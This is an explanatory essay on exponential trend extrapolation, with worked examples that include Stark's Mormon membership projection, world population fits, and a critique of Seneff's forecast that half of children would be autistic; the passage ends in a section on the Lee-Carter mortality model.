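# Forecasting long-run social trends with exponential curves

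## What an exponential trend forecast is

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the Mormon church, had 4.6 million members in 1980. In *The Rise of a New World Faith* (1984), the American sociologist Rodney Stark suggested that it might well have more than 250 million within a century.

Stark needed very little to get from one number to the other. The church has counted its members since 1830, so he could work out how fast the membership had been growing, and he then supposed that it would go on growing at something like that pace for another hundred years. He gives the details in a later book chapter, *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*. Membership had risen by an average of 61 percent a decade over the three decades to 1980. He tried two rates below that, and found that 30 percent a decade leads to about 64 million members in 2080 and 50 percent to about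 267 million. Anyone can check this with a calculator: take 4.64 million, multiply by 1.5 ten times over, and the answer is 267 million or a little more. (The real membership ran ahead of the higher path into the early 2000s and then dropped well behind it, to 16.7 million at the end of 2020, according to Stewart (2022), in *The End of Growth*.)

An exponential trend forecast fits a constant-growth curve to a historical series, meaning the values of one quantity at successive dates, and extends the curve past the last date. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, describe the wider family of methods, trend extrapolation, in the same two steps and add that success depends on picking a suitable curve. Some forecasters estimate the growth rate by regression, though Stark skipped the fitting and set his rates by judgment. Typical subjects are population,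 income per person and church membership, and the forecasts often reach decades ahead.

### The basic terms

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in every period, so each year's gain is larger than the last. The formula is y = a·exp(rt), where a is the size of the series at the start, y is its size after t years, and r is the growth rate. Because the formula compounds continuously, r is only roughly the percentage gained each year. For example, r = 0.02 works out at 2.02 percent a year, a difference that hardly matters for slow-growing social series. Mormon membership grew from 1,111,314 in 1950 to 4,639,822 in 1980, a factor of 4.175 in thirty years. The natural logarithm of 4.175 is 1.429, and dividing by 30 gives r = 0.048, or just under 5 percent a year.

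Doubling time is the time an exponential series takes to double. It is the T that solves exp(rT) = 2, where r is the growth rate, so T is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693/r, whatever the starting size. At 2 percent a year, the doubling time is about 35 years. A century contains just under three doublings, so the series grows to about seven times its starting size (1.02^100 ≈ 7.2). At 3 percent, it grows to about 19 times its starting size. A difference of one percentage point, which can be hard to detect in a few years of noisy data, therefore more than doubles the forecast for a hundred years out.

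On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 million to 10 million is as tall as the step from 10 million to 100 million. Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln y = ln a + rt, the equation of a straight line with slope r. An exponential series is therefore a straight line on such a chart, and a bend in the line means that the growth rate has changed. A forecaster can also estimate r with a log-linear fit, an ordinary straight-line regression on the logarithm of the series. The scale makes large errors look small, which is a drawback for people judging forecasts. On a chart that runs from one thousand to one billion, a forecast of twice the true value is only a twentieth of the chart's height above it.

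The fitting window is the span of years whose data the forecaster uses to estimate the curve. The horizon is the number of years the forecast extends past the last data point. Stark compared his rates with growth from 1950 to 1980, so his window was in effect thirty years, and his horizon was a hundred. Errors tend to grow with the horizon, even with much richer models than a single curve. The encyclopedia entry *Projections and Forecasts, Population* reports that the United Nations' projections for individual countries had an average error of 4.8 percent at five years and 17 percent at thirty.

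To check a method without waiting decades, forecasters run an out-of-sample test. They fit the curve to early data only, extend it, and compare the extension with the later data. The membership table in Stark's *The Basis of Mormon Success* (1998) is enough for a rough test. Church membership grew from 525,987 in 1920 to 1,111,314 in 1950, or about 2.5 percent a year. Another thirty years at that rate gives 2.3 million members in 1980, half the actual 4.6 million. Extending the growth from 1950 to 1980 in the same way gives 19.4 million for 2010, but the actual figure was a little over 14 million, as the Deseret News reported in *14 million mormons and counting*. Two trials on a single series are too few to judge the method in general, but they give some idea of the size of the errors.

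### Projection and forecast

Stark attached a condition to the number that people remember. The passage, which the blog post *Growth of the Church* (2007) reprints, begins "If growth during the next century is like that of the past". That makes it a projection, which states what follows if a trend continues, rather than a forecast, which states what will happen. *Population projections*, from the French research institute IPP, gives the conditional form as "if such trends continue, then such a population will result".

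The difference matters when judging who was wrong. Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in the introduction to a book on population forecasting, point out that a projection is correct by definition unless it contains an arithmetic error. In that sense Stark's projection is correct, because 50 percent growth per decade multiplies any number by 57.7 over ten decades, regardless of how the Mormon population actually grows.

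Readers usually forget that a projection is conditional. The Deseret News reporter dropped the "if" and wrote that by 2080 "267,452,000 people will be Mormons", and the precision of the figure makes it look even less hypothetical. Part of the reason is that many users do not consider the assumptions behind the numbers, as the Population Reference Bureau warns in *Understanding Population Projections*. But users also have a more respectable reason for reading projections as forecasts, which the demographer Nathan Keyfitz explained in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* (1984). He traced the distinction between projections and forecasts to the 1940s, when birth rates rose unexpectedly and official agencies were embarrassed by how wrong their estimates of future population had been. Demand for the numbers was too strong for the agencies to stop publishing, so they protected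 themselves from blame by presenting the figures as projections, which only work out the consequences of stated assumptions. Users went on treating the figures as forecasts because they reasoned that a census office would not publish numbers nobody could use, or choose assumptions it thought unreasonable. Keyfitz thought this a useful fiction, and he noticed that it extends to simpler statistics, since anyone who quotes a current growth rate or a doubling time invites the reader to imagine the rate continuing.

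Ahlburg and Lutz go further and call the distinction between projections and forecasts false in practice. Every set of assumptions gives a different projection, so there are infinitely many, and a demographer who publishes one or three of them surely picked those because they looked the most likely. They prefer the word "forecast" wherever there is any intent to predict, even if unstated. This seems right, and it applies to Stark. In 1984, as Stewart quotes him, he wrote that the Mormons "must lose their conversion capacities very quickly" if they were not to become a major world faith. He later described the projection as a "little exercise in the arithmetic of the possible", but an author who argues that an outcome is hard to avoid has made a forecast, even if the number itself is stated conditionally.

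In *Forecasts and projections*, the Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics regulator, says that a projection extends past trends into the future, while a forecast also allows for planned or possible changes of policy. Readers of government figures need to check which sense is meant.

### The case for and against extending a trend

Much of the appeal of exponential forecasting is that it requires few inputs. In the review *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data* (2001), Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, calls extrapolation reliable, objective, inexpensive, quick and easy to automate. The forecaster uses only past values of the variable and assumes that their pattern will continue. The standard method in demography, cohort-component projection, divides a population by age and sex and projects each group forward using its own assumed rates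 of birth, death and migration. That requires detailed data and a view about the future of each rate. An exponential curve requires one series and one growth rate, so a sceptic can quickly reproduce the forecast and identify which number to dispute. It also requires no causal theory, which is an advantage for something like religious conversion, where no accepted equation exists.

There is also evidence that more complex extrapolation methods add little accuracy. *Forecasting by Extrapolation* (Armstrong, 1984) reviewed 39 published comparisons of simple and sophisticated methods. In 21, the difference in accuracy was negligible. Of the other 18, 11 favoured sophisticated methods and seven favoured simple ones. But later researchers had challenged three of the 11, and three more used a technique available before 1960, which left five. Most of the comparisons covered short-range business and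 economic forecasts, so they are only weak evidence about forecasts over decades. They also compare extrapolations with each other, and a simple curve can be more accurate than a complicated one even when both are far off.

A bolder claim is that simple extrapolation predicts better than subject experts do. Its best-known advocate was Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and turned to long-range forecasting in the 1960s. In an essay on the institute's website, he calls it "a matter of record" that journalists and social commentators extending a trend have often out-predicted very skilled scientists and engineers. He argues that experts predict a slowdown because they can list the obstacles to further progress but cannot describe the inventions that will overcome them, since anyone who could would already be using them. But the past trend reflects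 people repeatedly overcoming similar obstacles, so extending it accounts for future inventions without having to name them.

That argument explains why experts might go wrong, but it needs evidence of how often they do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later gathered some 28,000 predictions from experts in politics and economics. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, the experts often did little better than chance, and simple rules for extending a trend usually beat them. This is good support for Kahn over a few years, but most of the predictions reached no further than a decade or so, and a simple rule can beat experts without being accurate. Kahn was more guarded in *Danger Invites Rescue*, which includes exponential curves among the tools for things that are relatively predictable, "at least in the absence of great perturbations".

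The standard objection is that no growth lasts forever. At 50 percent a decade, Mormon membership would pass eight billion, about the number of people now alive, in the 2160s. Slower growth only delays such implausible totals. In the United Nations' high-fertility scenario, the world's population eventually grows 0.9 percent a year, doubling every 77 years, and the encyclopedia entry on population projections notes that even this would in theory lead to implausible crowding. Defenders of extrapolation accept that growth has limits. Kahn, in *Introduction to World Economic Development*, grants that population and world output cannot grow indefinitely at current rates, and expected population to level off at two or three times its size at the time.

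So the disagreement is over when the growth will slow. The objection is true, and it rules out a forecast for the year 3000, but it does not help a forecaster judge whether a series that has grown at 2 percent for a century will do so for another thirty years. Many people have lost money and reputation by predicting a slowdown too early. The past data may not help either, since growth that is heading for a ceiling can look exponential for a long time. To predict when growth will slow, a forecaster has to know something about causes. Kahn called it "of the utmost importance" to understand when and why the curves flatten, and he based his own view of population on urbanisation, affluence, literacy and new methods of birth control. But a forecaster who does that gives up the method's main convenience, which is that it needs no theory of the variable. Armstrong also limits the role of extrapolation.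 He recommends pure extrapolation where the situation is stable and little is known about it, but where large changes are likely he ranks historical data last of four sources, behind analogous cases, laboratory experiments and field experiments.

The result of a trend forecast depends on the years fitted, the type of curve and the horizon. The church's membership grew by 31 percent a decade between 1900 and 1950 and by 61 percent a decade between 1950 and 1980. Extending the earlier rate from 1980 to 2080 gives 71 million members, while extending the later one gives 544 million. If the forecaster keeps the later years but assumes that the church will add the same number of people every year, instead of the same percentage, the forecast falls to 16 million. Stark's two rates give totals that differ by a third over a horizon of twenty years and by a factor of four over a hundred.

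## Choosing the series and fitting the curve

An exponential curve fits almost any rising series fairly well, including one that rose because the counting method changed. The forecaster therefore has to check the data before fitting a curve, and asking four questions will reveal most problems.

### Four checks on the data

A change in definition can look like a trend. In October 2026 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that nearly 17 percent of autistic eight-year-olds have profound autism, the most disabling form, down from its 2023 estimate of 27 percent. A curve through those two figures would show a rapid decline, but the CDC had changed the definition in the meantime. According to The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026), a child now has to function far below their age in daily life and also have either an IQ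 below 50 or little or no speech. Matthew Siegel of Boston Children's Hospital, who was not involved in the study, thought the new definition contributed to the drop, but the two figures alone are not enough to tell by how much.

A forecaster needs at least one year counted under both definitions to separate a change of definition from a change in the world. The CDC has such a year for autism among four-year-olds. *Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 4 Years* reports a prevalence of 13.4 per 1,000 children in 2010 and 17.0 in 2014, both under the fourth edition of the American psychiatric manual. That is growth of about 6 percent a year. Under the fifth edition, the 2014 figure is 14.1, and comparing it with the 2010 figure would give growth of only 1.3 percent a year. The forecaster can multiply the fourth-edition figures by 14.1/17.0, or 0.83, and join the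 two series at 2014. This assumes that the ratio was the same in earlier years, which is less certain the further back the series goes.

Some long series contain early figures that a scholar calculated by assuming a growth rate, and a curve fitted to them only recovers that assumption. Stark did this openly in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). He assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40 percent a decade, which gives 6.3 million in the year 300 and 33.9 million in 350. If someone copies his table into a spreadsheet without the explanation, a log-linear fit will return 40 percent a decade with no scatter. Real counts scatter, so a very smooth early stretch is a reason to find out where the numbers came from. Reconstructed figures for ancient population and output may have the same problem.

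A series may have come to a forecaster's attention only because it had just grown fast. A forecaster who cannot tell whether this happened can at least compute the growth of the whole group the series came from. The CDC's latest autism report, *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), compared children born in 2014 and 2018 by how many had an autism diagnosis, or special education for autism, by the age of four. Across 15 sites the rate for the younger group was 1.7 times as high, a continuous growth rate of about 13 percent a year. The rate hardly changed in Minnesota or in Austin, Texas, but in Puerto Rico, the site that would make the news, it was 3.1 times as high, or 28 percent a year. About 4.7 percent of Puerto Rico's four-year-olds had been identified with autism in 2022, and if that share kept growing by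 28 percent a year, it would reach every child born there in 2029. The surge probably has a local cause, since health programmes on the island have worked since 2017 to get children evaluated earlier.

A share cannot pass 100 percent, so it cannot grow exponentially for long once it is large. Seneff (2014), in the slides *GMOs and Glyphosate*, describes how US farmers adopted crops engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. These crops arrived in the late 1990s and made up 80 to 90 percent of the main crops by 2010, so their share could not double again. The usual remedy is to fit a straight line to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share. While p is small, p/(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so this fit nearly matches the exponential one, but the two diverge as p grows. When the exponential curve reaches 50 percent, the log-odds curve is at 33 percent, and when the exponential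 curve reaches 100 percent, the log-odds curve is at 50 percent. The log-odds curve never passes 100 percent, but it can still overshoot badly if the real ceiling is much lower.

### The forecast that half of children would be autistic

Stephanie Seneff, who made those slides, is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who blamed glyphosate for the rise of autism. In 2014 she told an audience in Groton, Massachusetts, "At today's rate, by 2025, one in two children will be autistic." Unicorn Children's Foundation quoted her in a blog post of 20 June 2014, *MIT Researcher's New Warning*. Snopes' fact-check, *Glyphosate Herbicide will Cause Half of All Children to Have Autism*, dates the talk to December, but only because it relies on an article that a campaign group published that month.

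Stephanie Seneff's prediction that half of children would be autistic was about children born in 2025, though most people took it to be about children alive that year. Vaxopedia's *Remember when Stephanie Seneff predicted that half of kids would be autistic?* (2024) reprints a 2015 interview in which she complained of being misquoted and explained that she had said half of all children born in 2025. Pacific Standard's *Research Gone Wild* quotes her as saying "half the kids born". The difference shifts the forecast by about a decade. The CDC counts autism among eight-year-olds and takes about three years to publish, so its figure for children born in 2025 should appear around 2036. Any series about people of a fixed age can be dated by year of birth or year of the count, and the forecaster has to choose one and tell the reader which.

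Benefunder's *Identifying relationships between toxic chemicals and disease*, a profile of Seneff's research, explains where the headline forecast of autism in half of the children born in 2025 came from. Extending the line on a log scale gives autism in a quarter of the children born in 2025 and in half of those born seven years later, which is growth of 9.9 percent a year. Seneff raised the 2025 figure from a quarter to half because she thought growth could be "worse than exponential".

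The chart is in the slides of a later talk, Seneff (2016), in *Impact of Glyphosate*. Its vertical axis is logarithmic and runs from 0.01 percent to 1000 percent, which should have been a warning, since a share of children cannot exceed 100 percent. The trendline is labeled "Expon.", Excel's label for a log-linear fit, and crosses 50 percent for children born in 2032. Seneff added that this would mean 80 percent of boys. At the same rate of growth, boys would pass 100 percent a little over two years later, and by 2060, where the chart ends, 800 percent of all children would be autistic. Snopes made the same objection with a rougher calculation, which gave 125 percent of the population by 2050.

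Shaw and colleagues report the latest CDC figure, 32.2 autistic children per 1,000 eight-year-olds in 2022, or one in 31. Those children were born in 2014, the year of the Groton talk. A line that reaches 50 percent in 2032 and doubles every seven years gives 8.4 percent for children born in 2014, more than two and a half times the CDC's 3.2 percent. Half of the children born in 2025 could still turn out to be autistic, but the share would have to grow by 25 percent a year for eleven years, compared with about 7 percent a year from 2000 to 2022.

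A forecast based only on the CDC's counts would have come much closer. By 2014 the agency had reported autism in one in 150 children born in 1992 and one in 68 of those born in 2002, which is growth of 7.9 percent a year. Extending that growth twelve years, to children born in 2014, gives 3.8 percent, not far above the true figure. The curve still reaches an absurd 50 percent, but in about 2047 instead of 2032.

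Seneff's line was probably steeper because it started earlier and lower. Her chart begins in 1970, and autism figures from that period are tiny. The best-known study, published in 1970, found 0.7 autistic children in every 10,000 in Wisconsin. Growth from that rate in the mid-1960s to one in 31 is about 11 percent a year. FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr. Misleads on Autism Prevalence, Causes* (2025) explains that the researchers counted children diagnosed with "early infantile autism", a diagnosis doctors no longer use, in clinical records from 1962 to 1967 and divided by the population. They did not examine the state's children. Eric Fombonne, an epidemiologist of autism, told the site that some groups like this study because its "very low starting point" accentuates the trend.

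Psychiatrists have also widened the criteria for autism since then. Clinicians once did not evaluate children with Down syndrome for autism, but now evaluate nearly every child referred for a full developmental assessment. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that doctors screen all children at 18 and 24 months. Starting with its 2018 count, the CDC stopped requiring a clinician to review a child's records before counting the child as a case. The most direct evidence on definitions comes from Utah, where researchers in 2012 re-examined the files of a 1980s survey. Of the people the survey had classed as not autistic, 59 percent were autistic by the newer definition. These were not the mild cases, since their average IQ was lower than that of the people originally counted.

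Researchers disagree about whether any of the rise in autism prevalence is real, and even two authors of the same CDC report differ. Walter Zahorodny called it a true increase and argued that awareness alone could not have caused a 300 percent rise in 20 years. Maureen Durkin attributed much of it to changes in definition, awareness and screening, but allowed for some real causes, such as older parents and more survivors of very premature birth. Studies of a single factor, such as a change in the diagnostic criteria, generally attribute a quarter to a third of the increase to it, and according to FactCheck.org no study has tried to account for all the factors together. The best test would be to measure successive groups of children in the same way, and a study of South Korean children comes close. *Study uncovers no evidence of autism epidemic, despite claims*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease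 centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that prevalence at age seven stayed between 2.0 and 3.4 percent in 12 successive birth cohorts, with no trend. This is good evidence against an epidemic, although only 881 of the 2,077 children who screened positive had a full assessment.

The dispute matters to a forecaster because the two kinds of growth end differently. Growth from better detection stops once doctors have found everyone who meets the definition. In the CDC's 2022 data, autism ranged from 9.7 per 1,000 eight-year-olds in Laredo, Texas, to 53.1 around San Diego, where a local programme has trained hundreds of paediatricians to screen early. If San Diego has found most of its cases, the rest of the country might catch up and level off somewhere near 5 percent. This guess may be low, because San Diego's four-year-olds are already at 6.1 percent. But it is based on what produced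 the growth, and it is a tenth of what Seneff predicted.

### Fitting the line, step by step

Once a series has passed these checks, the fitting takes a few minutes. World population from 1950 to 1970 is a good example because we can now compare the forecast with later data. The United Nations' 2024 revision puts the population at 2.493 billion in 1950, 3.015 billion in 1960 and 3.695 billion in 1970.

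The forecaster starts by taking the natural logarithm of each value, which gives 0.9135, 1.1038 and 1.3069, and then plots the results. Nielsen (2017), in *Application of Differential Equations in Projecting Growth Trajectories*, recommends reducing any trend to a straight line if possible, partly because departures from the line are easy to see.

Next comes an ordinary regression of the logarithms on time. The slope is

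r = Σ(t − T)(ln y − M) / Σ(t − T)²

where t is the year, T is the average year, y is the population and M is the average of the logarithms. Here T is 1960 and M is 1.1081. The years lie 10 before, 0 and 10 after the average, so the top of the fraction is 10 × (1.3069 − 0.9135) = 3.934, and the bottom is 100 + 0 + 100 = 200. The slope is 0.01967.

The slope is the growth rate, just under 2 percent a year, which means a doubling time of 35 years.

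Last, the forecaster extends the line and converts back. The year 2020 is 60 years after 1960, so the logarithm for 2020 is 1.1081 + 60 × 0.01967 = 2.288, and exp(2.288) is 9.86. The forecast is 9.86 billion people. (Strictly, converting back gives the median of the possible outcomes. The mean is higher by a factor of exp(s²/2), where s is the typical size of the errors in the logarithms. With errors of 10 percent that adds half a percent, which is small beside everything else that can go wrong.)

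The United Nations puts the actual population in 2020 at 7.89 billion, so the forecast was about two billion people, or 25 percent, too high. The growth rate averaged 1.90 percent a year in the 1950s and 2.03 percent in the 1960s, then 1.52 percent over the next fifty years. A forecaster in 1970 who worked out the rate for each decade would have seen it rising, and the figures would have given no hint of the later fall. Nielsen fits an exponential curve to the growth rate itself from 1963 to 2017, and that curve slopes downwards. Refitting the population series over other years changes the forecast a good deal.

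The starting figures are also uncertain. Many countries had no recent census in 1950, and demographers keep revising their estimates. In its 2019 revision, the United Nations put the 1950 population at 2.536 billion, about 1.7 percent higher than its current estimate. With the 2019 figures for all three years, the same calculation gives a growth rate of 1.89 percent and a forecast of 9.48 billion for 2020. Small corrections made half a century after the last data point raised that forecast by nearly 400 million people.

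### Other ways to estimate the growth rate

The log-linear fit has two common alternatives. The first is to fit the exponential curve y = a·exp(rt) to the raw values, choosing a and r to minimize the squared errors in those values rather than in their logarithms. No simple formula gives a and r, but a spreadsheet's solver can find them. The second is to calculate the average growth rate between the first year and the last, ln(last/first) divided by the number of years between them, and extend the series from its last value at that rate.

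The choice hardly matters for world population, but it matters a lot for Mormon membership in 1920, 1950 and 1980 (about 0.5, 1.1 and 4.6 million).

| Method | World population, growth rate from 1950–70 data | Forecast for 2020 | Mormon membership, growth rate from 1920–80 data | Forecast for 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear fit | 1.97% | 9.86 billion | 3.6% | 12.3 million |
| Least squares on raw values | 1.98% | 9.91 billion | 4.4% | 17.6 million |
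| First to last year | 1.97% | 9.88 billion | 3.6% | 13.8 million |
| What happened | 1.52% | 7.89 billion | 3.7% | a little over 14 million |

The raw fit gives the latest and largest values most of the weight. A 10 percent miss is an error of 464,000 Mormons in 1980 but only 53,000 in 1920, so after squaring, the 1980 miss counts 78 times as heavily. The fitted curve therefore passes within 0.3 percent of the 1980 figure but misses the 1920 one by 39 percent. Its growth rate is in effect that of the later decades, when growth was faster. The log-linear fit gives a 10 percent miss the same weight in any year, which spreads the errors more evenly. It is 11 percent too low in 1920, 25 percent too high in 1950 and 11 percent too low in 1980.

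The better fit depends on how the errors arise. If they are about the same number of people every year, as they might be with a fixed clerical error, the raw fit is right. In most social series the errors grow with the total, because a bad census or a bad year for conversions removes some percentage of it, so the log-linear fit is better. The raw fit looks better on an ordinary chart because it tracks the most recent points closely, but that is hard to defend as a reason for choosing it.

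The first-to-last method uses only the first and last values. The yearly growth rates, measured in logarithms, add up to the total change, so each middle value enters twice with opposite signs and cancels out. If the last year happens to be a peak, or the first a slump, the method overestimates growth, and the error affects the whole forecast. With three evenly spaced points, as here, the log-linear slope also ignores the middle value, so the two methods agree on the growth rate and differ only in where the forecast starts. With yearly data, they usually give different growth rates.

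The average growth rate between the first and last values is sometimes a better estimate than the regression slope. If the series varies around a fixed trend line and the deviations are independent from year to year, the first-to-last estimate has about 5.5 times the variance of the regression slope for 31 yearly values. But if shocks are permanent, the series is a random walk with drift, which changes each year by an average step plus a random shock. The last value then includes every shock so far, and the first-to-last average is the best estimate available. In a long series, the regression slope has about 20 percent more variance. Population is closer to this second case, because deaths and lost births in a famine also lower the population in later years. Church membership probably mixes the two, because a clerk can correct a bad count, but a shortfall in converts carries over into later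 years. It is sensible to compute both estimates and look into the reason if they differ by much.

### Why a good fit proves little

Regression software prints an R² beside every fitted line, which is the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1. The fit to world population from 1950 to 1970 has an R² of 0.9996, but its forecast was two billion people too high. The fit to Mormon membership has an R² of 0.97, even though the growth rate nearly doubled after 1950.

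R² compares the errors of the fitted line with those of a flat line at the average, and nobody proposes a flat line for a series that has grown nearly ninefold. Nearly all the variation in a trending series is the rise itself, so any line that rises by about the right amount will have a high R². In 1984 the economists Charles Nelson and Heejoon Kang showed that even a random walk with no drift, which has no trend, gives an average R² of about 0.44 when regressed on time.

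Correlation between two trending series misleads in the same way. Seneff's case included Nancy Swanson's chart of autism among six-year-olds rising in step with glyphosate use. David Gorski replied with a chart, reproduced by Big Think, in which autism rises just as closely with sales of organic food. A forecaster can better judge whether a straight line suits the data by plotting the residuals, the gaps between the actual logarithms and the line. In the population fit, the residuals are positive in 1950, negative in 1960 and positive in 1970. They are at most 0.4 percent, but a series whose growth rate is rising produces this pattern.

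The software also prints a standard error for the slope, a measure of how far the estimated growth rate is likely to be from the true one. The usual formula assumes that each year's deviation from the trend line is independent of the last, which is rarely true of social series. A church whose membership is above its trend line one year will usually be above it the next, because most of the members are the same people. One event may keep membership above the line for ten years, but the formula counts those years as ten separate pieces of evidence. The standard error therefore comes out too small, although the slope is not biased.

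In the simple case where each year's miss tends to be a fraction c of the previous one, plus something new, the true standard error in a long series is larger than the printed one by a factor of about √((1 + c)/(1 − c)). With c = 0.8, which is not unusual for yearly totals, the factor is 3. If the software prints a standard error of 0.1 percentage points for the growth rate, a range of two standard errors either way extends, after fifty years, about 10 percent either side of the forecast. With the correct figure of 0.3 points, the range runs from 26 percent below the forecast to 35 percent above it.

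The formula goes to infinity as c approaches 1, the value for a series whose shocks are never undone. The forecaster should then drop the regression and average the yearly growth rates, which gives the first-to-last estimate. If the yearly rates are roughly independent, the standard error of that average is their standard deviation divided by the square root of their number. This standard error is more realistic, but it still describes only the years in the data. World population after 1970 grew nearly half a percentage point a year more slowly than the fitted rate because people began having fewer children, and no calculation on the figures for 1950 to 1970 could have measured the chance of that.

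## Choosing which years to fit

Fitting an exponential curve to world population from 1950 to 1970 gives a growth rate of 1.97 percent a year. Growth has slowed since 1970, and a forecaster today must decide how many of the later years to include and whether to drop some of the early ones. The resulting growth rates differ by at most one percentage point, but over eighty years the choice can nearly double the forecast.

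### How a small gap in growth becomes a large gap in level

Suppose two fitting windows give the growth rates r1 and r2, and the forecaster extends both from the same last value, y. After h years the two forecasts are y·exp(r1·h) and y·exp(r2·h). Dividing the first by the second cancels y and leaves

exp((r1 − r2)h)

The ratio between the two forecasts depends only on the horizon and the gap between their growth rates. With a gap of half a percentage point, the higher forecast exceeds the lower by 5 percent after ten years, 28 percent after fifty and 65 percent after a hundred. With a gap of two points, like the one between Mormon growth rates before and after 1950, the higher forecast is more than seven times the lower after a hundred years.

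As of October 2026, the newest United Nations estimates of world population were from the 2024 revision. *World population*, a page by Population Matters, a British charity that campaigns on population growth, reprints the revision's figures for every year from 1950 to 2100. Calculated from the first and last year of each period, average annual growth was 1.97 percent for 1950 to 1970, 1.65 percent for 1950 to 2020 and 1.23 percent for 2000 to 2020. (A log-linear fit to the yearly figures gives 1.97, 1.68 and 1.24 percent.) If the 2020 population of 7.89 billion kept growing at these average rates, it would reach 38.0, 29.4 or 21.0 billion in 2100. The highest projection is 1.81 times the lowest because a difference of 0.74 percentage points in the growth rate compounds over 80 years to exp(0.0074 × 80) = 1.81.

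The UN Population Division's median projection is far below all three. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100.

Three windows could be lucky or unlucky choices, so it is better to try every start and end year. The table does this by decade. Each forecast starts from the last year of its window, as it would have for a forecaster working in that year.

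| First year of window | Ends 1970 | Ends 1980 | Ends 1990 | Ends 2000 | Ends 2010 | Ends 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 48 | 45 | 43 | 38 | 33 | 29 |
| 1960 | 52 | 46 | 43 | 37 | 32 | 28 |
| 1970 | | 41 | 40 | 34 | 30 | 27 |
| 1980 | | | 39 | 32 | 28 | 25 |
| 1990 | | | | 27 | 24 | 22 |
| 2000 | | | | | 22 | 21 |
| 2010 | | | | | | 20 |

*World population in 2100, in billions, from each fitting window.*

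The 1950 to 1970 window gives 48 billion here, rather than 38, because the curve starts from the 1970 population, as a forecast made in 1970 would have, and was already 25 percent too high by 2020.

The forecasts fall steadily from left to right, and nearly always from top to bottom, because growth has slowed in every decade since the 1960s. If they differed only because of noise, they would scatter. Adding the data for 2010 to 2020 lowered the forecast from data starting in 1950 by 11 percent. The UN also lowers its forecasts as births fall faster than it expected, but its figure for 2100 dropped by only 6 percent in the decade to 2024. According to Population Matters, the UN's 95 percent range for 2100 is 3.5 billion wide. The forecasts in the last column of the table, which use only windows a forecaster might defend in 2020, span more than 9 billion, and the lowest is still about twice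 the UN median.

### What a longer window gains and loses

The main reason to use a long window is that growth in any single year can be misleading. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses the same UN data, lists growth of 1.58 percent in 1960, during the great famine in China, and 2.28 percent in 1963, the fastest year on record. That 0.7-point change in three years is almost as large as the difference in growth between the 1950 to 1970 and 2000 to 2020 windows. Averaging over more years smooths out such shocks. If the yearly rates are independent, a window four times as long halves the standard error of their average.

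But a long window also includes years when conditions were different. According to the UN Population Division, women had 3.31 children on average in 1990 and have 2.25 now. A population curve fitted from 1950 partly bases its forecast for the rest of this century on growth that came with larger families. Even US income per person, the usual example of steady growth, grew faster after 1929 than before.

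The simplest version of the problem is a structural break, a date at which the growth rate changes lastingly. Suppose the rate changed by d points m years ago, and the forecaster averages growth over the last n years, where n is at least m. The old years pull the average away from the present rate by d(n − m)/n, which is the bias. The noise adds a variance of s²/n, where s is the standard deviation of the yearly growth rates. The expected squared error in the estimated growth rate is therefore

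(d(n − m)/n)² + s²/n

The error is smallest when years from before the break make up a share s²/(2md²) of the window. If that comes to more than 1, the forecaster should use every year available. The share is never zero, so in principle including some years from before the break always reduces the error. The share is larger when the series is noisy, when the break is small and when few years have passed since.

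For example, suppose a church's annual membership growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the underlying rate changed ten years ago. The table gives the typical error in the estimated growth rate, in percentage points.

| Size of the change | Only the 10 years since | Best window | Last 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.47 | 0.42 (18 years) | 0.45 |
| 1 point | 0.47 | 0.46 (11 years) | 0.83 |
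| 2 points | 0.47 | 0.47 (10 years) | 1.61 |

Dropping all the old years makes the forecast only slightly worse here, while keeping them can make it much worse. When the change is very recent, though, keeping old years can be better. With three years of data since the change instead of ten, the first column rises to 0.87, and after a change of half a point the fifty-year window does better, at 0.52.

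*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2007), by the economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann, shows that for a regression with one or more breaks, the best forecast can come from a window that starts before the last break, because the gain in precision can outweigh the bias. Using this result directly requires knowing the date and size of the break. In practice both are unknown, which Pesaran and Timmermann say makes the trade-off hard to exploit. They proposed choosing the window by its forecasting record, or combining forecasts from windows of several lengths, and used simulations to find out when these methods beat ignoring the breaks. Their analysis is mainly about forecasting the next period, though. An error in the growth rate does little harm one year ahead, but over fifty years it matters much more than any single year's noise.

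Many series change slowly, with no clear break. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (Hassler and Pohle, 2019) compares windows of different lengths for forecasting inflation and the volatility of financial prices. A medium-sized window, moved forward with each forecast, seemed to work best, although earlier work had often assumed that forecasters should use all the available data. Hassler and Pohle explain this by the same trade-off between noisy estimates and gradual change. The result is only suggestive for population or church membership, since inflation and volatility wander up and down instead of growing.

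### Death rates and life expectancy

Forecasts of death rates are a useful test of how much the window matters, because demographers extend an exponential decline and have compared the results of different start years. The standard model comes from Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter, who published it in 1992. They wrote the death rate m at age x in year t as

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)·k(t)

plus a small error. Here a(x) is the average logarithm of the death rate at that age, and k(t) is a single index of mortality for the whole population in year t. The last term, b(x), measures how strongly the death rate at age x responds when the index moves. Lee and Carter estimated all three from a table of past death rates and found that the index had fallen in a roughly straight line. They treated it as a random walk with drift and extended it at its average yearly step. If the index falls by the same amount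 every year, the death rate at each age falls by a constant percentage, faster at some ages than others.

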